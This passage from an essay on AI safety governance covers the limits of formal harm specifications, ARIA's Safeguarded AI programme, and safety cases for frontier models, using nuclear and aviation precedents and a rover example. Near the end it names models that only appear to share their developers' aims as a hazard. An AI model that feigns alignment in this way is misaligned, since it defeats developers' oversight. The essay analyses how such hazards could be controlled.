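This rule would also stop a biologist from making a harmless new protein until somebody had approved it, and the people who approve sequences can make mistakes. The critics are right that nobody can currently write a complete specification of harm, but much narrower ones would be valuable, as the proponents argue. The two sides still disagree about how much of the danger narrow specifications can cover, and how much useful work society would give up for cautious specifications.

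One large funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has recently changed direction. David Dalrymple, another co-author, launched its Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and would broaden the programme's tools to cover tasks such as verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will apply them to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity requirements are often easier to specify than harm to people, but ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI.

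### Safety cases

The main alternative to a complete specification is the safety case. The regulator sets a broad goal, the company argues from evidence that its system meets it, and reviewers look for weaknesses in the argument. According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s.

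Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Suppose the main claim is that the waste-store rover won't damage a drum. The narrower claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rover's program never chooses a route within a metre of a drum on its map | Proof by a model checker |
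| The map shows every drum | Survey of the store; comparison with laser scans during patrols |
| The rover stays within 20 centimetres of its chosen route | Physical tests |
| The rover can't damage a drum in any other way | Hazard analysis and expert judgement |

The proof covers every situation in its model. Somebody also has to list its assumptions, and the company can see from that list what other evidence it needs. But no proof can support the claim about other kinds of damage until somebody has listed those kinds, and an expert might still think of one that is missing, such as a battery fire.

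A company can treat a safety case as paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works, and that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible.

Since 2024, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have become increasingly interested in safety cases for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that the published proposals use the term but leave out much of the method. Most concentrate on release and argue that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous capability. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In the researchers' view, a proper safety case would begin before training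 and continue until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One template cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Another proposal considers only catastrophes involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

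They object to turning the arguments of safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its context. This is a good reason not to fix a whole safety case in formulas, but a developer can still formalise one claim and revise it when the system changes. They also doubt that formal methods can work for general-purpose neural networks. That doubt is well founded for proofs about the network itself, but weaker for proofs about a governor or an access control that limits what the network can do.

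Their treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They note that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if averting the catastrophe has infinite benefit, ALARP requires every measure that reduces the risk at all, including never building the model. ALARP is usable only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate limit on its probability.

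Feakins and colleagues sketch a better safety case for two hazards, models that help people make weapons of mass destruction and models that only appear to share their developers' aims. For each hazard, they look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. The sketch uses published research and doesn't assess a particular model, so it can't show whether the method would convince a sceptical reviewer. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can predict from a wing's design how it will bend, but AI developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its training in this way. An AI safety case may therefore have to rely more on tests. A record of earlier decisions would still let a reviewer ask, for example, why the developer left dangerous biology papers in the training data.
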